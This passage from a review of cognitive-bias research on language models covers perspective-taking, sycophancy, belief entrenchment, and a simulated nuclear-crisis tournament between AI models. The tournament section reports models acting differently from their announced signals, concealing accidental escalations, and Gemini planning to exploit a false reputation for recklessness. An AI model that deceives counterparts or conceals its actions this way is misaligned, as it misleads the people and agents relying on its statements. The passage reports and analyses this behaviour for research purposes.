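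Asking the models first which blocks the director could see made them choose the hidden block more often. In six GPT models, the rate rose by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered that first question correctly. A researcher who had only asked the two questions together would have concluded that the models understood the director's view but ignored it.

Guo and colleagues think the extra question changed how the models interpreted the request. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" may seem to be about the model's own view. The models rarely chose the hidden block when the second question was about which block the director meant. When the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1 per cent of replies gave a correct report but chose the wrong block.

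In an earlier version of the task by a different Zhang and colleagues, first asking about the director's view had the opposite effect, raising correct moves from 12 to 59 per cent. Guo and colleagues could not say which of the many differences between the two designs explained the opposite results, but in both cases the question changed the behaviour the researchers were trying to measure.

This criticism applies less to Zhang's role-play study. Zhang used separate prompts to ask what the character could perceive, so the question could not have affected the character's replies. Unclear instructions explain some of the leakage, since adding a rule that the character knew only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but net use was still above 60 points.

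### Whether the leak is a curse of knowledge

Zhang calls the leak of a hidden fact in role-play a curse of knowledge, but Camerer and colleagues' weight *w* measures a different error, that of misestimating what another party knows. Most of Zhang's models did not make this error, since they answered correctly when asked what the character had understood, yet their characters still revealed the secret.

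*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) defines "perspective-taking failure" as speaking from one's own viewpoint even though the other person's is available. It treats the curse of knowledge separately, as a case of wrongly believing that the other person shares one's background. By these definitions, most of Zhang's results are perspective-taking failures. GLM-4.7-Flash comes closer to the curse of knowledge, since it answered that the character understood every foreign sentence.

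Zhang's label has some support. People doing the displacement task can also say that Vicki did not see the violin move, but their knowledge still affects where they expect her to look. In a similar test by Zhang, four models had a character choose which of two places to search. When the hidden fact was changed from the first place to the second, the models had the character choose the second place 49 to 63 points more often. In the original displacement study, people who knew which container held the violin rated Vicki 11 points more likely to look there.

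The two figures are not comparable, though. Vicki remembers where she left her violin, which gives people a good reason not to choose the true location. Zhang's characters had no information about either place, so even a slight influence from the hidden fact could decide their choice. The test shows that the fact influenced the characters' choices, but it can't show that models have a stronger curse of knowledge than people.

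### Estimating what people will find difficult

A more direct test is to ask a model which questions people will get right. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. They then compared these ratings with difficulty levels based on real students' results.

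The models were poor at ranking the questions by how hard students found them. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the students' results and 0 means no relation, they averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. The stronger models' ratings also clustered towards the easy end, so they overestimated the students.

That is the direction the curse of knowledge predicts, and many of the questions were easy for the models. More than nine in ten models could answer 70 per cent of the hardest third of the medical questions. But if a model judged difficulty from its own performance, it should have rated the questions it got wrong as harder. Li and colleagues compared questions a model had got wrong with questions it had got right, and found that the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56 per cent of the time on average, where chance would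 give 50.

The models therefore overestimated students, but there is little sign that they did so by judging from their own success. The design may have hidden such an effect, because the models were given the correct answer with each question they rated, and an answer can make any question look easy in hindsight. Researchers could measure the effect of seeing the answers by having a model rate the same questions with and without them.

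Telling the models to act as weak students barely changed their scores. GPT-5 answered 92.4 per cent of the SAT maths questions correctly with normal instructions and 91.4 per cent as a weak student. Li and colleagues count this as a curse of knowledge too, but here, as in Zhang's leak, the models failed to act on a limit. A model could accurately estimate how often a weak student fails and still be unable to imitate one.

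*Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) compared a model's predictions with people's own reports of how well they understood hospital discharge summaries. For one long summary, 30 per cent of people chose one of two answers that the model never predicted, which the study takes as a sign that the model overestimated their understanding. But the model's predictions were less varied than the real answers, and it might have missed the people who struggled simply for that reason.

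### Writing for readers who know less

A writer can misjudge what readers know without stating an estimate of it. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that models explained medical diagnoses in simpler language to less educated readers, but their explanations were still more complex than public health guidance recommends. The study measured complexity with readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length. These formulas can show that a text is too complex for its audience, but not whether the model misjudged the readers or kept to its usual style.

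Testing what readers learn is more informative. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scored science news articles by how much non-expert readers learned from them. Ordinary model-written articles were often on topic but omitted or imprecisely stated a relation that readers needed. People learned more from articles by a model trained on examples selected with simulated readers.

The simulated readers were language models told, for example, to skim and not check details. Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a capable model can convincingly imitate such readers. Still, the improvement among real readers shows that even an imperfect stand-in can help. *JRE-L* (2025) instead used a smaller model as the reader, and an editor model examined the smaller model's notes for signs of what the article had failed to explain. A small model really does know less, although its gaps may differ from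 a human beginner's.

Christian and Mazor made a small observation that comes closer than any of these results to showing a model overestimating what its reader knows. When they let models consult a fresh copy of themselves, the models sometimes sent the copy the facts of a case without the question, as though it could see the earlier conversation. The copy had only the message, so it could not tell what it was supposed to decide.

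## Whether language models cling to their first judgement

A model continuing a conversation has its earlier answers in its context window, and these may influence what it writes next. Researchers have studied several such effects, often calling them "consistency" or "confirmation bias".

A model that has judged a rival country to be hostile might keep that judgement when strong contrary evidence arrives. It might also rate the rival as more hostile after writing a speech denouncing it, although writing the speech gave it no new information. Or it might read an ambiguous report of a troop withdrawal as further evidence of hostility. Only this last error is assimilation, the subject of Jervis's Hypothesis 1. A model that keeps its judgement despite contrary evidence may have misread the evidence, as in assimilation, or may have ignored it.

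### Keeping a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether showing a model its own earlier answer makes it more likely to keep that answer. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, and asked it 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt gave Gemma another model's answer and accuracy, and let it choose again.

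The experimenters invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no opinion, with any stated accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. In half the trials they also replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx", which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 85 and 39 per cent, respectively. Some of these changes were due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

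Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, an increase that chance does not explain. The experimenters calculated confidence from the probabilities Gemma gave to the two answers. Seeing its answer gave Gemma no new information, since the answer came from knowledge it still had. In effect, Gemma counted its own answer twice, as the teacher in Rabin and Schrag's example did with her mark.

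A model could also keep its answer by copying it without looking at the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time and its own answer 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was not merely copying. It still kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, although the question was very easy.

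### Giving way too easily

The same experiment found the opposite failure. If Gemma is 80 per cent sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Gemma's confidence should therefore fall by 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, that would take its confidence to 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. Agreement had only 1.1 times the correct effect.

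Gemma switched answers much more readily than a Bayesian would. On a question with two answers, a Bayesian switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than her confidence in her own answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if her confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

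An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have had no effect. Gemma's reaction suggests that the mere presence of a contrary answer influenced the model, regardless of the answer's value as evidence.

The same model can show both failures because they depend on different parts of the context window. When its earlier answer is visible, the model becomes more confident in it, and explicit disagreement makes it less confident. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far above or below the correct level Gemma's confidence in its first answer ended.

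| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no opinion | 0 | +21 |
| Agreed | +5 | +9 |
| Disagreed | −30 | +9 |

When Gemma saw both its own answer and a disagreement, the two errors partly cancelled out. A researcher who tested only that combination would have found only slight overconfidence and missed the two much larger errors.

Kumaran and colleagues also found both errors in GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured answers it could see, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

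A related failure is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's opinion whether or not it is correct. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes sycophancy to training on human feedback, which can reward agreeable replies. Gemma's adviser was presented as another model, so a tendency to please the user is a less obvious explanation for its switching. A researcher could test for sycophancy by attributing the same disagreement, with the same stated accuracy, to the user in some trials and to another model in others.

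Sycophancy could strengthen a person's image of a rival even if the model had no image of its own. If an official tells a model that a neighbouring country is hostile, the model may repeat her view, and she may mistake it for a second opinion.

### Early assumptions in long conversations

Users often leave out details at first and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the instructions either all at once or bit by bit through simulated users. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions came bit by bit. Models often made assumptions early, attempted a complete solution too soon, and then relied too much on that attempt.

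This looks like Jervis's Hypothesis 3, which says that people keep an established image when contrary information arrives gradually. However, the later instructions often supplied missing details rather than evidence against a belief. If someone asks for a train timetable and later mentions that she travels on Sundays, the model has to revise its work, but it may not have misread anything.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that early assumptions are not simply errors. The simulated users never corrected a wrong one, which made them unusually passive. A model that expects users to object can reasonably treat their silence as approval. If a model is 50 per cent sure of an assumption, and users correct wrong assumptions 80 per cent of the time, silence should raise its confidence to:

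0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

If users never correct anything, it should stay at 50 per cent. The drop in performance may therefore come partly from a wrong expectation about users. Rewriting the users' input to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance, which supports this view. But a model's earlier attempts could still have influenced it, as Gemma's visible answers did. Researchers could test this by blanking out the attempts while keeping everything the user said.

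### Matching an attitude to one's own behaviour

People who agree to write an essay against their own view often shift towards the view they defended. They usually shift more if they believe they chose to write it. Psychologists commonly attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, or an essay about the normal distribution as a control. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions, using its broad knowledge of him and the world. Their second experiment had 900 runs. In half of them, they told the model which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

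The table gives the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay it had written, and moved further when the prompt offered a choice. The effect of choice was just as large after Lehr and colleagues controlled for each essay's quality and slant, as rated by another model, so better essays did not explain it.

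They point out that these effects are far larger than those in people, but the comparison is misleading. A standard deviation among people reflects their different opinions, but here it reflects repeated runs of one model, which may vary little. If they do, the same shift on the rating scale would look much larger for the model when measured in standard deviations.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected to the conclusion that GPT-4o has something like a human sense of self. They argued that everything a model writes depends on its context window, and that small changes to a prompt can have large and unexpected effects. According to the preprint of their commentary, an essay's slant shifted GPT-4o's ratings even when the model had not written the essay. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins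 et al.* (2025) that they had never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data invalidated their critics' evidence.

The critics have a good explanation for the basic shift. A favourable essay in the context window could make favourable text more likely, whoever wrote the essay. GPT-4o's ratings also shifted a great deal when it had no choice, which is unusual in people. The extra effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but offering the choice also changed the prompt's wording. A stronger test would show GPT-4o a conversation in which another writer receives the same offer and produces the same essay. If GPT-4o's ratings shifted just as far, the effect would not depend on GPT-4o having made the choice itself.

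*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), by Malberg and colleagues, uses a similar comparison to test escalation of commitment, which means carrying on with a failing course of action. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates how likely it is to change the decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to someone else.

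Models can show this bias much more strongly when they deliberate with other agents. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) found little escalation in 4,000 trials where a model decided alone. In 500 trials where several agents deliberated, the escalation rate was 46.2 per cent when some agents outranked others and 99.2 per cent when all were equals. Combining organisational and personal pressures also made escalation common. In 2,000 further trials under these pressures, models put an average of 69 per cent of their allocation into failing divisions.

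### The Martingale Score

A model that grows more certain as it reasons may have found good arguments, so one example seldom shows whether it was biased. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a model's first opinion predicts, across many questions, how that opinion will change.

For a Bayesian, the expected change is zero. Take an analyst who thinks a rival is 60 per cent likely to be hostile and is waiting to hear whether it has called up its reserves. A hostile rival would do so with probability 0.8 and a peaceful one with probability 0.3. The chance of a call-up is therefore:

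0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6

A call-up would raise her belief in hostility to 0.48 / 0.6, or 80 per cent. If there is no call-up, her belief will fall to 0.12 / 0.4, or 30 per cent. Her expected belief after the news is:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

She knows that the news will change how convinced she is, but the possible rise and the possible fall average out to zero. If she expected the news to leave her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

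To compute the score, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many pairs of first and later beliefs:

later belief − first belief = *M* × first belief + constant + error

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be close to zero. If *M* is positive, beliefs that start higher tend to move up more, or down less. For example, if *M* is 0.1 and beliefs of 50 per cent do not change on average, beliefs of 80 per cent rise to an average of 83 and beliefs of 20 per cent fall to an average of 17.

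The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. They forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o also estimated the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. When models reasoned alone, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions.

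These scores are for a single step, and the effect can build up over several. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps and 50 per cent remained the neutral point, a belief of 60 per cent would rise to about 64 per cent in forecasting and 77 per cent on opinions. Telling models to think critically barely helped, with an average score across all the tests of 0.072, compared with 0.075 when they were given no instruction.

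Random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge overrates a first belief by accident, its next estimate will probably be lower, which lowers *M*. Writing style is a more serious alternative explanation. A model that leans towards an answer from the start may open cautiously and finish firmly, as people do when they write an argument. Its wording would then grow more confident in a predictable way even if its reasoning had not changed its belief.

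For forecasts, the combinations with scores further from zero were also less accurate, so the score seems to reflect more than style. For decisions about papers, He and colleagues did not find this link. They studied how models respond to their own reasoning rather than to outside evidence, so *M* measures something closer to talking oneself into a view than to misreading a report.

### From facts and opinions to an image of a rival

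CogBias leaves this gap open. Its list of biases includes confirmation bias and belief perseverance, and it cites Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment. But Huang and colleagues test that part of the list with questions about social stereotypes, in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover confirmation bias.

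CogBias takes its questions on judgement from Malberg and colleagues' set of 30 biases, which includes confirmation bias, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). CogBias's overall result for judgement may therefore include some relevant questions, but an average over so many biases doesn't measure any one of them separately. CogBias also lists sycophancy, but its main measure for that group is how often models pick the first option in a list. They did so 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance.

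The experiments on Gemma, the Putin essays and the Martingale Score all used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated them on models released in 2026. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests whether longer reasoning changes six biases, including confirmation bias and escalation of commitment. It uses five of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios for each bias, too few to estimate any one of them precisely.

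None of these studies gave a model an image of a rival and then tested how it read new evidence. Gemma answered factual questions, and the Martingale Score was applied to forecasts, opinions and papers. The Putin experiment comes closest in subject, but it measured how much the model approved of Putin and gave the model no new reports about him. Models have made bad forecasts about opponents in a simulated nuclear crisis, but bad forecasts can have many causes besides assimilation.

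A direct test could follow Darley and Gross, who gave people different first impressions of a girl and then showed them the same video. A researcher would invent a country, give a model either a hostile or a peaceful history of it, and then add the same ambiguous report. The model's final belief could reasonably depend on the history, so the researcher should also ask how likely the report would be if the country were hostile, and how likely if it were peaceful. If the report is equally relevant after either history, the ratio of the first answer to the second should be the same. A higher ratio after the hostile history would be evidence of assimilation.

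## How language models read opponents in simulated crises

Researchers have often had language models play rival countries in wargames, usually to see how far the models escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also measured how well the models read each other. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

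### How the games worked

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model produced four things in order:

1. A reflection on the crisis, including how far it could trust the rival's word and how well the rival understood it.
2. A forecast of the rival's next move.
3. A signal announcing what it intended to do.
4. An action, which did not have to match the signal.

The rival saw the signal only after both sides had acted.

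The models chose their actions from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. A full conventional assault scored 80, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, a tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

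Payne could compare every forecast with the move that followed, which gave him the standard of accuracy that historians usually lack.

### The size and direction of forecast errors

In the table, each error is the rival's actual move minus the model's forecast, so a positive average means the model predicted more restraint than the rival showed on average.

| Model | Average size of error | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
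|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression, Gemini overestimated it, and Claude's errors almost balanced out. Jervis's Hypothesis 8 predicts that actors will overestimate hostility, so only Gemini's errors fit it.

Payne also averaged the errors from only the turns on which a model underestimated its rival. The averages ranged from 135 to 179 points, and he called this an optimism bias. But the errors on those turns are positive by definition, so their average would be positive even for an unbiased forecaster. It measures the size of the underestimates, and only the average over all turns can show whether a model tended to underestimate or overestimate its rival.

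The scale also makes errors hard to compare. The conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, while some of the nuclear ones are 150 apart. A model that expected limited sanctions (20) and faced a ground offensive (70) was within 50 points. A model that expected a nuclear threat (350) and faced a tactical nuclear strike (450) was off by 100, although those two options are only one step apart.

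A model's average error also depends on which opponents it faces. In the games without deadlines, Claude's average action scored 187 and GPT-5.2's scored 78. A model that forecast 150 on every turn would seem 37 points too optimistic against Claude and 72 points too pessimistic against GPT-5.2. To show that a model generally expects restraint or aggression, a researcher would need to have all the models forecast the same opponents.

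### Forecasts of restraint before GPT-5.2 escalated

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It was usually restrained, and its rivals learned to expect restraint. It won six of the eight games that had a deadline, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Payne gives four cases in which the rival had just forecast a much milder move.

| Game | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose | Forecast too low by |
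|---|---|---|---|
| Resource contest, turn 15 of 15 | Claude expected a conventional assault (80) | Tactical nuclear strike (450) | 370 |
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude expected a nuclear test or demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy cities (850) | 600 |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 | Gemini expected a nuclear threat (350) | Final warning before a strategic strike (950) | 600 |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | 625 |

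In the standoff, GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude, which was close to winning, interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but it did not adjust its forecast to account for this.

Claude and Gemini described GPT-5.2's past behaviour fairly well but gave too little weight to the deadline. Many turns of restraint were good reason to expect more, but GPT-5.2 had held back while it still had time to recover. In at least three of these games it was behind with few turns left, so holding back meant losing. In Jervis's terms, Claude and Gemini seem to have misread GPT-5.2's situation rather than its motives.

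Payne picked these four dramatic misses after seeing the results, so they cannot show how often the models made this mistake. A fairer test would include every forecast made near a deadline about a losing rival, including those where the rival held back. GPT-5.2 also made more large underestimates than the models it surprised. The percentages in the first table imply about 31 for GPT-5.2, compared with 14 for Gemini and 11 for Claude.

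### Projection

Projection is the egocentric bias of attributing one's own way of thinking to someone else. Payne thinks it explains some of GPT-5.2's mistakes.

In one game, Claude repeatedly acted more aggressively than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", writing that Claude either could not foresee how others would see its choices or could not control its escalation. Payne argues that Claude did this deliberately, and that GPT-5.2 valued consistency too much to consider that possibility. In another game, GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be overestimating what its nuclear signals could achieve. Payne counts this as projection too, because GPT-5.2 was attributing to Claude the errors that GPT-5.2 itself would try to avoid.

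GPT-5.2 was less consistent than this account suggests. It departed from its signals by at least 50 points on about a quarter of its moves, more often by doing less than it had announced. It could also interpret Claude's behaviour as deliberate. On turn 19 of one game, it wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them".

Judging roughly from the averages, GPT-5.2 might have started from its own likely behaviour and adjusted too little for its rival's. If it had expected Claude to behave exactly as it did itself, its forecasts in the open-ended games would have been 109 points too low (187 − 78). Its average error over all games was 43, but about 80 of its 280 forecasts were about its own copy, in a game that ran for 40 turns. If those forecasts had no bias, its average error against other models was about 60, still less than 109.

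Projection explains Gemini's errors less well. Ten of Gemini's 14 games had deadlines, and in games with deadlines its average action scored 180, compared with 198 for Claude and 200 for GPT-5.2. Projecting its own behaviour onto its rivals should have made Gemini underestimate them slightly, but it overestimated them.

Payne's quotations cannot establish whether the models were projecting, since a model could reach the same wrong conclusion without assuming that its opponent behaves as it does. A researcher could test for projection by giving several models the same record of a game and asking each to forecast one player's next move. If the models that usually show restraint also forecast more restraint, projection would be a good explanation, because all the models would have the same evidence.

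### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose an action scoring 125 or more, the software sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The software disclosed the accident to the model that had it, but showed its rival only the more aggressive action.

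There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. The software prompted models to consider revealing their accidents, but none told its rival that an escalation had been unintended. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now thought Gemini was more reckless than it was, and planned to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since an aggressor could just as easily claim one. But such a claim can help when both sides want to avoid war, as Kennedy's explanation of the stray U-2 flight may have done in 1962.

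Claude once worried that an accidental escalation had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. Its rival had seen only an aggressive move, so unless Claude's later restraint revealed that reluctance, Claude was treating a private attitude as visible, which resembles the illusion of transparency. Payne reports that Claude more often correctly noted that its rival did not know a move had been accidental.

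Payne reports that the models read their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain others' behaviour too much by character or intent and too little by circumstances. After one accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent was consistently biased towards escalation and sent unreliable signals. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns.

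### How likely an escalation was to be an accident

Blaming intent is only an error if the rival had good enough reason to suspect an accident. Suppose that accidents affect a share *a* of an opponent's moves, and that the opponent deliberately exceeds its signal on a share *d* of the others. If every accident also takes the move above its signal, the chance that a move above its signal was an accident is:

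*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*)

The 329 turns contained 658 moves, so 46 accidents affected about 7 per cent of them. If the opponent deliberately exceeds its signals 60 per cent of the time, the chance of an accident is:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.6) = 0.11

If it does so only 3 per cent of the time, the chance is:

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.03) = 0.72

Whether an act is probably deliberate or probably accidental therefore depends on which opponent took it. Accidents happened only on moves that scored 125 or more, at rates of 5 to 15 per cent, so the next table also gives the results for those rates.

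| How often the opponent deliberately exceeds its signals | Accidents on 5% of moves | On 7% | On 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 64% | 72% | 85% |
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 37% |
| 60% | 8% | 11% | 23% |

Claude exceeded its signals on 60 per cent of its moves above 500 points and on 3 per cent of those below 200. Neither figure cleanly measures deliberate behaviour, because most of the options below 200 carried no risk of an accident, and some of the moves above 500 may have reached that level only because of an accident.

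Another way to estimate the chance is to use all of a model's moves. Claude exceeded its signals by at least 50 points on 17.8 per cent of its moves. If accidents affected 7 per cent of its moves and always produced a gap that large, they would account for 39 per cent of these escalations. For GPT-5.2, which did so on only 9.9 per cent of its moves, the figure would be 71 per cent. Both figures are rough, because the accident rate may have differed between the models and some accidents were too small to count.

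A rival that saw Claude exceed a signal could therefore reasonably think the move was more likely to be deliberate. Gemini's remark was mostly sound as well. Even if accidents affected 15 per cent of moves, four or more would occur in only about one in 450 five-turn sequences, so Claude had almost certainly exceeded some of those signals on purpose. A rival that saw GPT-5.2 exceed a signal had much better reason to suspect an accident. But both of Payne's examples concern Claude, and he did not count how often models considered accidents as an explanation.

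In a direct test, researchers would ask a model after each unexpected escalation how likely it was to have been an accident. The model would face one opponent that often escalates further than it signals and one that almost never does. A good judge would answer about 11 per cent for the first and about 72 per cent for the second, as in the two calculations. If a model gave low figures for both, even though it knew how common accidents were, that would be evidence of the fundamental attribution error.

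The forecasts of restraint before a deadline may be better evidence of this error than the accidents are. Claude called GPT-5.2 a systematic bluffer, treating its restraint as part of its character, but much of that restraint depended on having time left.

### What the game told the models about their rivals

The models based their views of each other partly on their briefings, as well as on behaviour. One side's briefing described the rival leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" risk tolerance. The other side's briefing called its rival an imperialist power whose leader was obsessed with his image. GPT-5.2 described Gemini in almost the same words as the first briefing and cited the leadership profile as its source, but Payne treated the description as spontaneous.

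Payne answers that each model played both sides and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the briefings did not determine how the models played, but it does not show that the models would have judged their rivals the same way without the briefings.

The software's record of past moves raises a more serious problem for the claim about accidents. Each model received its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, with large gaps between the two marked. The software also listed the worst cases separately and labelled them deceptions. These stayed on the list for ten turns or more, each losing about 15 per cent of its weight every turn. An accident could go onto this list like any other escalation, so a model that took the accident for a deception might have been repeating the software's label. There was no such list for restraint, so evidence of hostility stayed in the record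 longer than evidence of goodwill.

Some scenarios also described the rival as hostile. According to the prompt for the first-strike scenario, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that expected aggression there was relying on what it had been told. The scoring rewarded escalation too, so a model could read its rival correctly and still attack to win territory.

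The tournament had only 21 games, and the turns within a game are not independent. It also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people given the same briefings, record and scoring would have read their rivals better. Models released since then may behave differently.

### Other simulations and later criticism

Earlier studies looked at escalation more than at how models read opponents. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, without a predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues' US–China wargame, also from 2024, compared models with humans, which Payne's tournament did not. Payne summarizes that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and could not model meaningful differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues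 (2026) give a milder summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, saying that models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and change with the scenario. The Rivera and Lamparth studies both used models that are now old.

How much a model escalates depends heavily on how researchers set up the game. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. They cut its average escalation score by about half, either by making its output less random or by adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation. The model's original score therefore does not measure a fixed tendency to see others as enemies or to attack them.

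Even without such changes, a model may answer differently the next time. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, about 151 nuclear policy scenarios and ran every prompt five times with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A revealing remark from one of Payne's games might therefore not recur if he repeated the game. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. This suggests that models associate different behaviour with different countries, but it does not show how they would read North Korea as an opponent.

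*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models act once they are told that others are dangerous. It divided 25 AI agents, playing townspeople, into two groups and repeatedly added statements to their context, such as that they felt physically threatened by the other group. Threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as threats to values and traditions. Friendly or neutral contact with the other group, which arose without prompting, reduced later hostility. Because the researchers supplied the agents' beliefs about the threat, the study shows the effects of those beliefs but not whether models form them by misreading evidence. Payne's briefings may have had a similar effect on his players.

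*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, criticises Payne's accident rule because accidents could only make a move more aggressive, and Payne counted the results as the models' own behaviour. Accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks by raising GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. Payne reports this clearly in several places, yet he also cites GPT-5.2 as a model that was willing to go to 1,000. In his notes on the two Gemini games, Payne also compares Gemini's forecasts with 1,000 rather than with GPT-5.2's actual choices, which makes them look too low by 650 and 900 points instead of 600 and 625. If he scored all the forecasts this way, every model would seem somewhat too optimistic, because accidents never made a rival's move milder.

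Nobody seems to have repeated the whole tournament. The nearest attempt is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

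League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives models are given in a game rather than from the models themselves. They ran each version only a few times, and their design also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move instead of choosing from a list, so they could not tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. If the model also forecast its rival's move each turn, the same games could show whether it escalates because it expects an attack or because it has been told to win.

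## Misunderstanding between AI agents that hold different information

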